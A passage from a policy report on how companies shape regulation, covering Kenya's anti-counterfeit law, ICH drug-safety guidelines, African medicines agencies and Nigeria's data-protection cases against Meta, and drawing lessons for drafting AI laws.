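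Musunga's statement is unusually direct evidence from a company and suggests co-drafting, but it does not establish who wrote "or elsewhere". The EastAfrican's *Anti-fakes bill threatens access to generics* (2008) reported that the government had already published a version of the bill in 2007, so the committee cannot have written that first version. However, the companies had been seeking support for a law for some years.

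The companies benefited from working through a local association. Sisule Musungu, an intellectual-property expert, told Mbatiah that Kenya's leaders would see a complaint from the association as a problem for Kenyan manufacturers. The Act also allowed the association's chief executive to sit on the board of the agency that would enforce it, according to a leaked US embassy message, *Cable 09NAIROBI86* (WikiLeaks, 2009).

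Before the bill passed, health groups warned that it could affect generic medicines. Parliament made only slight changes to address these concerns, according to Afro-IP's *Kenya acta law passed* (2009). Three Kenyans living with HIV then challenged the Act in the High Court, arguing that it threatened their rights to life, dignity and health. In April 2010, the court suspended the Act's application to medicines until it could decide the case.

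Judge Mumbi Ngugi ruled for the petitioners on 20 April 2012. She found that the Act had "failed to clearly distinguish between counterfeit and generic medicines" (quoted in UNAIDS 2012) and called on parliament to remove the ambiguity. Legal commentators describe the ruling's scope differently. Musungu wrote that month that Ngugi had found three sections unconstitutional, covering the definition, the offences and the power to seize goods. Omolo (2021), in *Rethinking Patricia Asero Ochieng and Two Others v. The Attorney General*, mentions only the definition and examines whether Ngugi's reasoning was legally sound.

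The case shows that the wording was dangerous, but not that patients went without medicine because of it. The Act had not taken effect in early July 2009, so it cannot have applied to medicines for as long as ten months before the suspension. The correction depended on three patients who were willing to sue, a constitution that protected health and a court that would act. A country without these might have kept the definition.

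### The companies' case

The safety argument had a real basis. A malaria tablet with no active ingredient can kill someone whom a real one would have saved. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, says that counterfeit drugs cause "huge health problems" and hurt honest manufacturers, who have to compete with them. Quimbee's *Asero Ochieng v. Attorney General* reports that the Kenyan government defended the Act in court as a way to protect people from unsafe fakes.

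The law needed to target poor-quality medicines. Christa Cepuch of Health Action International told Mbatiah that enforcing intellectual-property rights "will never ensure quality of medicines". Generics can be excellent, and patent owners can produce contaminated batches. Inspecting factories and testing samples would catch bad medicines whoever made them, but would require more skilled staff than checking who owns a patent.

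The companies also argued that patents pay for research. Developing a drug is expensive and copying it is often cheap, so few companies would invest in new drugs if competitors could copy them immediately. This argument for patents is strong in rich countries but weaker where most patients cannot afford the patented price, because stronger protection there brings in little extra money for research. *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World* makes this objection to data exclusivity. A company could also reasonably worry that cheap drugs from poor countries would be resold in rich ones, but governments could restrict those exports without denying the drugs to local patients.

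### Finding the same problem in an AI bill

Strict safety duties, such as independent assessment, can favour established companies over newcomers. To help find a clause that does this, a drafter can ask whether a newcomer's safe product could break the rule and whether an established company's dangerous product could comply with it. Both were possible under the opening words of Kenya's definition.

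Suppose an AI bill said, "Nobody may deploy an adapted AI model without written authorisation from its original developer." A company could defend this on safety grounds, since adapting a model can remove its safeguards. But a Nairobi startup that had carefully tested its crop-disease adviser would break the law by deploying it if the developer had ignored its request for authorisation. The developer could release a faulty adviser of its own without breaking this clause. A better clause would require testing before release, both for adapted models and for the original developer's own products.

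Guatemala's rules suggest that an AI law might also let a developer stop the regulator from using the developer's safety tests to assess anyone else's product. Every startup that built on the same model would then have to repeat tests that the regulator had already seen. The developer may deserve some payment for the tests, but the law could require startups to share the cost instead of repeating them.

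Kenya's AI Bill reserves no seats for companies on its advisory committee, whereas the Anti-Counterfeit Act allowed a manufacturers' representative onto the enforcement agency's board. If a later draft of the bill gave an industry association a seat, officials would need to know which companies belonged to it and whether those companies could use the law against competitors.

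## Drug-safety standards written jointly by regulators and industry

Drug companies helped draft Kenya's counterfeit law, which put generic medicines at risk. For more than three decades, they have also helped write the rules for testing their own products, and hardly anyone wants to end that arrangement. Company scientists sit on the groups that draft the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) technical guidelines on how to test, make and monitor medicines. ICH is probably the best precedent for anyone who wants AI developers to help write safety rules.

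### From first draft to national rule

In the 1980s, a company that wanted to sell a drug in the United States, Europe and Japan often had to repeat animal tests and clinical trials, because each regulator had its own requirements. Regulators and drug-industry associations from the three regions founded ICH in April 1990 to remove the duplication. By 2021 it had produced 67 guidelines, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). They cover subjects from the shelf life of tablets to the reporting of side effects.

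| Step | What happens | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts from regulators and industry write a technical document | The working group |
| 2a | ICH's members consider the document | All members, including industry |
| 2b | Regulators adopt it as a draft guideline and open it to public comment | Regulators |
| 3 | Regulators consult in their own countries, and the working group revises the text | The working group |
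| 4 | Regulators adopt the final guideline | Regulators |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into its own rules | Each regulator |

Regulators and industry draft international drug-safety standards together. EUPATI's patient guide, *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, explains that the person who leads the drafting may come from industry. The European drug-industry association, EFPIA, appoints experts to every ICH working group.

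Industry can slow a draft guideline at step 2a, where ICH looks for consensus, but if consensus fails, only regulators vote on adopting the final version. Companies have more say over which subjects ICH takes up, because a management committee recommends new topics and industry associations held five of its 13 seats in 2018. A safety problem that companies would prefer to leave alone might never reach a working group, although the eight regulators on the committee could propose it.

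An ICH guideline is soft law until a regulator implements it, and regulatory members are expected to do so. Japan turned the guideline on clinical trials into a ministerial ordinance, as *Survey Results and Recommendations from Japanese Stakeholders for Good Clinical Practice Renovation* describes.

### What the 2015 reform changed

For its first 25 years, ICH was an informal conference that relied heavily on industry money. In October 2015 it became an association under Swiss law, and its members now pay fees. Lindström-Gommers, the first chair of its assembly, wrote in *ICH Reform* (2016) that the change was meant to separate regulators' decisions more clearly from those of the companies they regulate, make ICH more open, bring in more countries, give it a legal identity and reduce its dependence on industry funding.

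The most important change came slightly earlier, in 2012, when ICH agreed to give regulators the final say over guidelines. ICH wrote this into its governing articles as part of the reform. PharmTech (2015), a trade magazine, described the result as a two-part process in which industry and regulators share responsibility for the technical content and regulators alone are responsible for adopting it.

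The reform also opened membership to other countries, on terms that a small agency would struggle to meet. To join, a regulator had to have attended at least three meetings in the previous two years, appointed experts to working groups and implemented three basic guidelines, and it had to pay its own travel costs. In May 2021, 58 percent of the 759 experts in the working groups came from the eight founding and standing members, which represent the US, the EU, Japan, Canada and Switzerland.

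The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) had grown to 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026, from 18 and 33 five years earlier (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026). Most African states still receive its standards only after they have been written.

### Did industry weaken the tests?

In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued that ICH had relaxed some toxicology requirements and presented this as scientific progress. For long-term studies in animals such as dogs, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had generally wanted 12 months, while Europe accepted six. In 1998 ICH settled on nine.

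The test became shorter for Americans and, at least on paper, longer for Europeans. A toxic effect that appears only in the eleventh month would now go unnoticed in the American test. Companies saved time and animals by running one study instead of two. Whether the change weakened the American standard depends on how many harmful drugs the three months cut from the test would have caught. Regulators could check this in their own files of past studies, but a ministry without such files would have had to rely on the companies' answer.

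ICH also works because companies want every market to accept the same trials, which only demanding standards can achieve. If the FDA did not trust a guideline, it would ask for extra tests, and companies would have to run separate trials for each market again. In the model of a biased adviser, letting the firm write the rule benefits the ministry when their aims are close. Drug companies' aims are fairly close to regulators' on how to run a trial but much further from them on how long a patent should last, which may be why the same companies look so much worse in the history of patent law.

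### The clinical-trials guideline

ICH's best-known text is its guideline on good clinical practice, E6. It covers how to obtain patients' consent, what an ethics committee must review, how to record data and when to report serious side effects. ICH issued it in 1996, added to it in 2016 and replaced the whole text with a third revision in January 2025. An annex on newer kinds of trial followed in June 2026.

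Few critics complained that companies had made E6 too lax. *Stakeholders' views on the most and least helpful aspects* reports their objections that the earlier versions were inflexible, hard to follow in poorer countries and confusing for trials that no regulator would review, and that ICH had written them without enough openness or outside involvement. In 2016, more than a hundred researchers from 22 countries made similar points in an open letter.

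An inflexible standard can discourage useful research. Sponsors often read E6 as requiring staff to visit every hospital and check trial records line by line against patients' files. A multinational can pay for this and recover the expense through the price of a drug. A university in Kampala comparing two old malaria treatments cannot recover it, because it has no drug to sell. If the university abandons the trial, patients lose the benefit of a comparison that no company had a reason to make. Costly independent assessments of AI systems would hurt small developers in the same way.

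ICH responded to these objections in the third revision. Under the new text, sponsors should match their checks to the trial's risks and focus on errors that would endanger patients or distort the result. ICH also published its draft principles in 2021, about two years before the formal consultation, and academic researchers had more chances to comment.

This probably answers the complaint about flexibility better than the one about poorer countries. "Proportionate" checks require judgement, and sponsors who fear a strict inspector will keep doing every check. There is also little evidence of what researchers in poorer countries wanted. *Stakeholders’ recommendations for revising Good Clinical Practice* found no part of E6 that a majority of respondents thought needed revising, but the survey was only in English and few people outside North America and Europe took part.

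Local conditions can also make a sound standard unsuitable. ICH's basic guideline on shelf life was designed for the climates of its founding members, so a tablet that passed at 25°C might still spoil in a hot, humid warehouse. An agency that copied only this guideline would not have protected its patients from that risk. ICH adopted a separate guideline for hotter climates in 2003 but withdrew it in 2006, after countries disagreed about the right humidity, and left such standards to the World Health Organization (WHO) and regional bodies.

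### The African Union's model law

An agency needs legal powers to apply technical standards. In January 2016 African heads of state endorsed the African Union Model Law on Medical Products Regulation. The model law provides for an agency that can license manufacturers and importers, register medicines, inspect factories, oversee trials and recall products. It also lets that agency cooperate with foreign regulators and use their work.

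The AU's development agency led the project, and donors including the Gates Foundation paid for much of the wider programme to align African medicines rules. No drug company is known to have supplied the wording. Unlike the Bangui Agreement on patents, the model law has no force in a country until its parliament passes it. The AU missed its target of having 25 countries pass it by 2020.

### Maturity levels

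WHO measures the capacity of regulatory agencies with its Global Benchmarking Tool, which has more than 250 indicators covering functions such as registration, inspection, laboratory testing and the monitoring of side effects. Assessors place each agency on one of four levels. An agency at level 1 has some elements of a regulatory system, and one at level 2 performs part of the essential work. GMP Publishing's *WHO* describes level 3 as a stable, well-functioning system and level 4 as an advanced one that keeps improving.

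WHO names the qualifying agencies in its *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026), updated in August. Senegal and Rwanda were the seventh and eighth African countries to reach level 3, and Ethiopia followed in 2025, bringing the total to at least nine of the AU's 55 members. Kazakhstan became the first in Central Asia in April 2026 (WHO, 2026). In the early 2020s, WHO estimated that about 70 percent of countries worldwide were below level 3, which would leave a little under 60 at or above it.

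A level can apply to only some products, as in Kazakhstan, where it covers medicines and imported vaccines. Still, the tool gives a government a list of specific weaknesses to fix, and outsiders do the scoring. Wallsten's study of telecommunications could record only whether a regulator existed, but a researcher could use WHO's scores to study how good a regulator has to be.

### Using another regulator's work

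Most agencies could not assess every medicine themselves, so they rely on other regulators' assessments. Suppose an agency has five assessors who each work 200 days a year. If a full assessment takes 50 days, they can complete 20 a year. If they instead spend five days on each product, reading a trusted regulator's report and checking only what differs locally, they can complete 200.

WHO helps agencies decide which other regulators to trust. By August 2025, 39 agencies held its highest status, WHO-Listed Authority (WHO, 2025). Most of them belong to the European Union's regulatory network, so the list offers fewer than 39 independent sources of judgement. Each agency still chooses which of them to rely on. WHO's similar list for medical devices leaves "the ultimate responsibility and decision" with its users (WHO, 2026).

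Relying on another regulator's assessment changes the pattern of mistakes as well as their number. If a small agency working alone would miss 20 percent of dangerous defects and the FDA would miss 5 percent, the agency avoids three-quarters of its misses by relying on the FDA. But if ten countries rely on the same FDA report, a defect the FDA misses reaches all ten. If each had done its own assessment, one would probably have found the defect and could have warned the others. It therefore makes sense for an agency to use the foreign assessment and spend the time it saves testing samples from local pharmacies, where a foreign regulator cannot help.

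The report must also describe the same product. A European approval of tablets made in a Belgian factory is poor evidence about tablets with the same name made elsewhere.

### The African Medicines Agency

The African Medicines Agency (AMA) is meant to organise this sharing across the continent. Governments agreed its treaty in 2019, but the agency began operating only in October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026) reports that 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty by October 2026.

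That month, the agency launched seven technical committees and opened two hubs at its headquarters in Kigali. One hub will train national regulators, drawing on African agencies at level 3, and the other will advise manufacturers before they apply for approval, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026). The agency has given early scientific advice on an Ebola vaccine candidate from Egypt. It also published a joint paper with the EU's medicines agency on starting Ebola vaccine trials, covered in RAPS's *EMA and African counterpart create guidance on Ebola vaccine clinical trials*.

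The AMA does not replace national regulators, as its director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, stresses in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026). A country with a weak agency will still have to police its own pharmacies. Staff at the second hub who advise a manufacturer for two years may find it harder to reject the product afterwards. Separating advisers from assessors would reduce that risk.

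### Approvals, inspections and bad medicines

Shared standards seem to have made approvals faster. East African regulators, who began assessing applications together in the 2010s, reported cutting registration from about two years to about one. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai et al., 2016) found that new products were typically approved in sub-Saharan Africa four to seven years after a company first applied in a rich country. Michel Sidibé, the AU's envoy for the AMA, said in October 2026 that some still wait "five, six years", though this was a remark at a launch and not a measurement.

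Those figures come from the programme itself and compare the same countries before and after the programme. Other changes, such as extra staff, may explain part of the gain. The figures also measure speed, and an agency could approve medicines faster by checking them less thoroughly.

Progress on inspections has been slower, even among rich countries. Several regulators have agreed to share their inspections of factories that make active ingredients. They readily exchange inspection plans, but RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* describes only moderate progress on sharing inspection reports, and joint inspections fell by half from the previous reporting period. Small agencies that can't afford to send inspectors to India or China need the inspection reports most.

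The evidence on substandard and falsified medicines is the least encouraging. WHO reviewed 100 studies in 2017 and found that 10.5 percent of samples from low- and middle-income countries failed quality tests. Many of the researchers sampled where they expected problems, so the true share could be lower. No published study seems to have shown that the share falls once a country adopts the model law or reaches level 3. A working inspectorate probably makes some difference, but nobody has measured how much.

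### The Gambian cough syrups

In 2022, around 70 children in The Gambia, most of them under five, died of kidney failure. WHO issued an alert that October about four syrups made by an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals. Laboratories had found that they contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, two poisonous industrial chemicals that can contaminate the solvents used in syrups. Maiden denied wrongdoing. India's government said its own tests had found no contamination, but WHO stood by its results.

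Diethylene glycol was already known to be dangerous. It killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, which led the US to require safety testing before a drug went on sale. International specifications already set a limit for the chemical, and laboratories had long known how to test for it. Gambian law had required importers to register medicines since 2014. According to Reuters, an official investigation found that the importer had not registered the syrups, and in 2023 the government dismissed the two most senior officials at the medicines agency.

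India and The Gambia had each left the other to check the syrups. India had licensed them only for export, and its health ministry said that importing countries normally test what they buy. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test them. Relying on a trusted regulator's approval could not have helped, because no such regulator had assessed the syrups for its own patients.

The case offers little evidence about whether companies should help write standards, since the text was adequate whoever wrote it. It does show that an adequate standard achieves little if nobody tests the product. The Gambia later made Indian exporters pay for tests before shipment, and India ordered its own tests on exported cough syrup. Neither rule required new science. India's order did not cover its domestic market, and in 2025 children in India died after taking another contaminated syrup.

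### What AI regulators would need

Joint drafting has been tolerable in medicines mainly because the regulators have expertise and more bargaining power than the companies. The FDA employs toxicologists and statisticians who can reanalyse a company's trial data, and no company can sell a new drug in the US without the agency's approval. In most countries, an AI developer can release a system without government approval. A ministry with two AI specialists writing standards with Google and Microsoft would have neither the FDA's expertise nor its power to block sales.

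Publishing drafts is the easiest condition to copy, because a government can do it without hiring anybody. ICH publishes its drafts before regulators adopt them, but after companies have agreed on the technical content, so critics join late. Kenya's Senate and Brazil's Congress published their AI bills, while ASEAN showed its draft guide to companies in confidence.

Liability gives drug companies a reason to want standards that work. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle American claims over its painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks. Courts have far less experience with harm from AI systems, and proving that a model caused a particular loss can be hard. Suing a foreign company is difficult in either field. In 2023 an Indian court convicted two Maiden Pharmaceuticals executives of exporting substandard medicine to Vietnam about a decade earlier.

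Outside inspection is probably the hardest condition to reproduce for AI. A medicines inspector can enter a factory, take a sample and compare it with a written specification. AI has few specifications that precise, and a developer can change an online model after an evaluator has tested it. Relying on foreign AI evaluations would also require a foreign agency with the power to demand access and a record of catching faults. The FDA took decades to build such a record.

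## Data-protection law: copied texts and uneven enforcement

Data-protection laws govern how organisations collect, use and share information about people. They are probably the closest precedent for AI rules. They bind many of the same companies, and in countries such as Kenya the data-protection office is the nearest thing to an AI regulator. Nigeria and Kenya took much of the wording of their laws from the European Union, while business associations reportedly helped to write Ecuador's detailed rules. Nigeria has tried to enforce its law against Meta, with mixed results.

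### Why governments copied the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use a person's data. People can ask to see, correct or delete the data a company holds about them. An independent authority in each country can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

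Nigeria issued its data-protection regulation in 2019. Techpoint Africa's *Africa’s AI policy* finds that the regulation's definitions and its rules on consent, deletion and transfers abroad follow the GDPR, at times almost word for word. The article also lists Kenya, Ghana and South Africa as countries with GDPR-style laws, but Ghana and South Africa passed theirs in 2012 and 2013, before the EU adopted the GDPR. Their European wording more likely comes from the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

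Copying gave a small ministry a complete, tested text without the consultants and workshops that the ITU's model laws had needed. It also meant that foreign businesses could expect familiar rules. And it might help trade, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, such as Argentina and Uruguay. But the EU also looks at whether an independent authority enforces the law, so a copied text alone is not enough.

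Multinationals also had some reason to like the copied laws. A company that already complied with the GDPR in Europe could reuse its forms and procedures in Lagos, while a Nigerian retailer had to develop its own from scratch.

### What the copies left out

According to Techpoint Africa, Nigeria's 2019 regulation did not require companies to report data breaches, set weak penalties, and omitted children's rights and safeguards around automated decisions. The last omission matters most for AI, because the GDPR's safeguards apply when software alone makes an important decision, such as whether a person gets a loan. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 filled most of these gaps.

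Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 caps fines at five million shillings or 1 percent of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, where the GDPR applies the higher of its two limits. Even the largest company therefore risks no more than about $38,000 under the Kenyan law. Kenya's AI Bill sets the same limit for skipping a risk assessment.

It is not clear from the word alone who wanted it. It also protects a startup with $200,000 in revenue, which could be fined at most $2,000 in Kenya but, in theory, up to €20 million in Europe. Legislators may have been thinking of Kenyan firms, but in that case they could have limited the gentler rule to small companies, as the EU later did in its AI Act.

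### Facebook's earlier lobbying

Companies lobbied hard over European data rules before other countries copied them. In March 2019 the *Observer* and *Computer Weekly* reported on internal Facebook documents leaked from a Californian lawsuit. The documents described Facebook's efforts to win over politicians in Europe and in countries including India, Brazil, Argentina and Malaysia, partly by offering investment. In one account, Facebook executives wanted a promise that Canada would not claim jurisdiction over non-Canadians' data if the company built a data centre there. A Canadian minister reportedly sent the assurance the same day. Facebook said its opponents in the lawsuit had picked the documents to tell one side of the story.

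The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff asked for, but lobbyists writing to their own managers may exaggerate what they achieved. The EU still adopted the GDPR in 2016, with provisions for large fines.

Copying the European text had an underrated advantage for Nigeria. European officials and legislators had already spent four years arguing with the companies over it, so it had survived lobbying that Nigeria's own drafters could hardly have withstood. But Nigeria also copied any concessions the companies had won in Brussels.

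### Ecuador's 2023 regulation

In September 2019 researchers found personal records of about 20 million Ecuadorians, more than the country's living population, on an unprotected server. The scandal helped to produce a data-protection law, which took effect on 26 May 2021. In January 2021 the digital-rights organisations Derechos Digitales, APC and Access Now had sent the National Assembly an analysis of the bill with suggested improvements.

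The law left many details to a presidential regulation. A state office for public registries prepared a 71-article draft and held working sessions on it on 18 and 19 November 2021. The law firm ECIJA (2021) announced that it was helping with the drafting. The Ecuadorian outlet Primicias reported that industry associations participated but other sectors had almost no input, as summarised by Peñarredonda and colleagues.

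ECIJA's own description suggests that it co-drafted the regulation, but the firm joined two days of meetings on an existing draft and may have done little more than comment. The government issued the regulation nearly two years later as Decree 904, published in the official gazette on 13 November (Registro Oficial, 2023). President Guillermo Lasso left office ten days after publication. Showing which clauses industry changed would require comparing the 2021 draft with the decree.

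One clause lets a corporate group appoint a single data protection officer, the person who checks that an organisation follows the law, according to EY (2023). A group that owned a bank, an insurer and a hospital could save two salaries this way, but the one officer might have too much to check. The GDPR also lets a group share an officer, provided that every company in it can easily reach that person, so the clause could just as easily have been copied from EU law as proposed by a Quito business association.

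The industry associations also had less to gain from the regulation than from the statute. A president's regulation in Ecuador may not contradict the law it implements, so it could not cut the fines or abolish anyone's rights. The fines were already low by European standards, with a maximum of 1 percent of turnover. The legislature had set them through a more open process than the one used for the regulation, and digital-rights groups took part in the debate.

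Delay probably weakened Ecuador's data-protection law more than its wording did. According to Primicias' *Empresas se adaptan a la Ley de Protección de Datos*, Ecuador could impose administrative sanctions from 26 May 2023. At that point it had neither the regulation nor a superintendent to impose them. The first superintendent, Fabrizio Peralta Díaz, took office in 2024. Similarly, Indonesia still lacks its data authority.

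Peralta has since met industry representatives several times. Peñarredonda and colleagues report that Pablo Nieto of the trade association ALAI met him that year to discuss specific regulatory issues. In April 2025 Peralta travelled to ALAI's conference in Mexico City and met Nieto again. He denied any pressure and said ALAI had asked only "to be listened" to. Regulators normally meet the companies they regulate, so it would be more useful to know whether consumer groups get as many meetings.

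Ecuador's data-protection authority is at least active. In August 2025 it issued binding rules on deleting personal data and removing names and other identifiers from it, according to EY's *Regulación sobre el tratamiento de datos personales en Ecuador* (2025).

### Laws, authorities and fines

The UN trade body UNCTAD found in December 2021 that 61 percent of African countries had a data-protection law. Tanzania, Ethiopia and Malawi have since passed theirs. Most of the larger Latin American countries have one too, starting with Chile in 1999 and Argentina in 2000. Counting laws does not show which countries have a working regulator. Some countries, such as Ecuador, set up an authority only years after passing the law. Mexico abolished its independent data-protection institute in 2025 and moved the work into a ministry.

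Several authorities issued early fines in 2023, mostly to targets close to home:

| Country | Fined organisation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A small telemarketing company | 14,400 reais (about $3,000) |
| South Africa | The national justice department | 5 million rand (about $270,000) |
| Kenya | A digital lender, a Nairobi restaurant and a school | 9.4 million shillings in total (about $64,000) |

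These fines show that the three authorities could complete a case, but they are little evidence that the authorities could do so against multinationals, which have more lawyers and often keep few assets in the country. Fines are also an incomplete measure of enforcement. Brazil's order on AI training, for example, changed Meta's conduct without a fine, and a regulator that settles privately may not publish a sanction.

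Budgets are just as hard to compare. The Kenyan office's five-year plan averages about $19 million a year, while Ireland's data commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, had about €28 million in 2024. If the plan were fully funded, the Kenyan office would not be tiny, but its fines would still be too small to trouble a multinational.

### Nigeria's $220 million penalty

In January 2021 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told users to accept a new privacy policy that allowed more sharing of their data. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) began examining the policy that May. *Investigation into Possible Violations of the Rights of Nigerian Consumers* (2023), by the FCCPC and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), describes how WhatsApp obtained users' agreement. A pop-up asked them to accept the policy, with an arrow that let them go back to their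 messages. The pop-up appeared more often over time, and eventually the arrow disappeared, so users had to accept to keep chatting.

Meta disputed almost all the claims against it, including that WhatsApp dominated its market. The competition commission gave the company several chances to respond in writing, met its representatives in March 2022 and commissioned an independent market study in May 2023. The 63-page report followed that November.

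Nigeria's copied text was useful here. The FCCPC and NDPC pointed out that Nigerian users had protection similar to that of Europeans under the GDPR, yet Meta had given Europeans a different privacy policy. Investigators could compare the two policies. It is also harder for Meta to argue that rules are impractical when it already follows them elsewhere. A distinctively Nigerian law might have suited the country better, but it would have made that argument easier.

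Meta offered remedies in April 2024, but the competition commission considered them inadequate. The commission imposed a $220 million penalty on 18 July, according to *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), an analysis by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. The commission's statement gives the date as 19 July, the day it announced the penalty. The order also required Meta to add a screen where users could refuse to share extra data.

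The Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal largely rejected Meta's appeal on 25 April 2025. It upheld the $220 million penalty, added $35,000 for investigation costs and struck out one of the orders because it had no legal basis, according to FCCPC (2025). It also confirmed that the commission could act on data protection even though another agency regulates that field.

21st Century Chronicle reported that the orders also required WhatsApp to return to its 2016 data-sharing policy, stop passing Nigerians' information to Facebook without consent and submit a letter of compliance by 1 July 2025. Meta had 60 days from 30 April to pay.

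WhatsApp responded that the order misrepresented how its service worked and that it could not operate in any country without Meta's infrastructure, Leadership reported in *220m fine judgement will affect our services in Nigeria*. Meta warned in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, Dawn reported. The competition commission called this a calculated attempt to turn the public against it.

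Two months after the payment deadline, Meta was still running all three services in Nigeria, and neither side would say whether it had paid the fine, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025). In September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that the company was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the competition commission.

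The penalty equals about half a day of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024. Delay reduces the burden further, since at 5 percent interest the company gains $11 million for each year it doesn't pay. Richer regulators also face delays. As Techpoint Africa notes, Meta also appealed against a $1.3 billion European fine in 2023, and appeals usually suspend payment.

### The $32.8 million case and its settlement

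The data commission had opened a separate investigation of Meta on 20 September 2023, concerning the data of more than 60 million Nigerians. On 18 February 2025 it issued eight orders and demanded a "remedial fee" of $32.8 million. Meta sued in March, claiming it had not had a fair hearing. A judge refused to suspend the orders while the case was pending. In October the two sides told the court they were close to a deal, which they signed on the 30th. The Federal High Court made it a judgment on 3 November.

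The terms stayed private until the newspaper *Premium Times* obtained certified copies. Its report, republished by allAfrica as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), compares the settlement with the original orders.

| Subject | Orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising based on personal data | Get express and specific consent immediately | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
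| Sending data abroad | Stop unless the commission approves | Provide safeguards |
| People who don't use Meta's services | Stop collecting their data through users | Not specifically mentioned |
| Impact assessment | Assess effects on human rights and democracy | Meet the Act's existing requirements |
| Money | $32.8 million | The commission's legal fees |

Meta also promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards, but admitted no wrongdoing. The data commission gave up the right to bring new proceedings over the same matters, though it can still act on other breaches. If Meta continues an advertising practice that the commission already condemned, Meta's lawyers will probably argue that the practice is part of the old dispute.

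Reports conflict on whether Meta paid any of the $32.8 million. The data commission told BusinessDay that it had reduced the sum and that Meta had paid part of it to the government, but did not disclose how much (*Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue*). The terms that *Premium Times* describes include no such payment. A separate arrangement could explain the difference, and a treasury receipt would confirm a payment. An association of privacy lawyers has threatened to sue, arguing that the commission had no power to give up the money in negotiations.

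The data commission's spokesman, Itunu Dosekun, defended the settlement as a way to correct breaches without harming business. He pointed to privacy campaigns on Facebook and a project to translate the Act into local languages. Raising awareness is a reasonable aim, since one Nigerian analyst told *Premium Times* that many users and organisations don't understand basic data-protection standards, but the campaigns could have gone ahead alongside the original orders.

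The settlement also made Meta a sponsor of data-protection work in Nigeria. In June 2026 the data commission launched a two-year programme with Meta's support, which includes training for data protection officers and research on policy for AI, cross-border data transfers and platforms, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). Microsoft had already supported AI training for the commission's staff. The commission insists that its powers are intact, and legally they mostly are. But Meta is providing a legislative subsidy to a regulator that recently accused it of breaking the law, on subjects where Meta wants particular policy outcomes.

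### Private lawsuits

The settlement binds the data commission, but it doesn't stop Nigerians from suing. On 25 September 2026, a Lagos judge ruled for an advocacy group and five individuals who objected to Meta's use of their data for advertising. Meta argued that its terms of service were a contract that made this use necessary. The settlement's phrase "an appropriate lawful basis" had left room for that argument, but the judge rejected it (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*).

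The judgment came 254 days after the applicants filed, while the data commission's investigation took 17 months. The applicants had asked for $200 million and won $100,000. Meta also had eight weeks, until 20 November, to file a sworn statement that its operations in Nigeria comply with the Act, and it can appeal the judgment.

*Nigerian court says Truecaller's consent doesn't cover contacts* (Eleanya, 2026) reports that the Lagos High Court ruled against Truecaller, an app that identifies callers. The court held that one person's consent does not justify using somebody else's phone number. The data commission had told Meta much the same about people who don't use its services, but the settlement also left this subject out.

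But lawsuits are an unreliable substitute for a regulator. That same month, another court dismissed a $25 million claim against Meta because the applicant had not provided enough evidence that the company had misused her data (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). In 2023, the competition commission made a company explain where it stores data, which an individual can't do.

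### What made the cases possible

Nigeria's competition commission could enforce competition, consumer and data rules in one case. ARTICLE 19 contrasts this with the EU, where several authorities examined the same WhatsApp policy with little coordination. The Nigerian commission borrowed technical expertise from the national IT agency instead of hiring its own.

Careful procedure also helped. The tribunal found that Meta had had ample opportunity to respond. By contrast, in June 2026 a court voided a 60-billion-naira penalty that Nigeria's advertising regulator had imposed on Facebook's Nigerian company. The court held that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. Writing letters and waiting for answers takes time, but it requires fewer specialists than inspecting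 software.

The main allegations were also fairly easy to prove, because investigators could read WhatsApp's policies and see the pop-ups without access to the company's code.

Smaller countries can copy all of this, but they don't have a market the size of Nigeria's. Meta had a strong reason to stay in Nigeria, where it had more than 60 million users. Lesotho has a little over two million people, so its government would have to take a threat to withdraw Facebook more seriously.

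Nigeria's record is therefore strong evidence that a state with few specialists can investigate a multinational, penalise it and win an appeal. There is much less evidence that Meta changed its behaviour. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data-protection lawyer, told *Premium Times* that he saw no strong evidence of a noticeable shift in how the company treats Nigerians' data. He thought its current privacy notices and consent options were part of a global system shaped by stricter regulators, especially in Europe. Tracy Keshi, who works on technology policy at a Nigerian journalism centre, said that without independent audits, changes behind the interface were largely unverified. But she thought it set a good precedent that the data commission could get any commitments from a large platform.

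### Imported text against industry-shaped text

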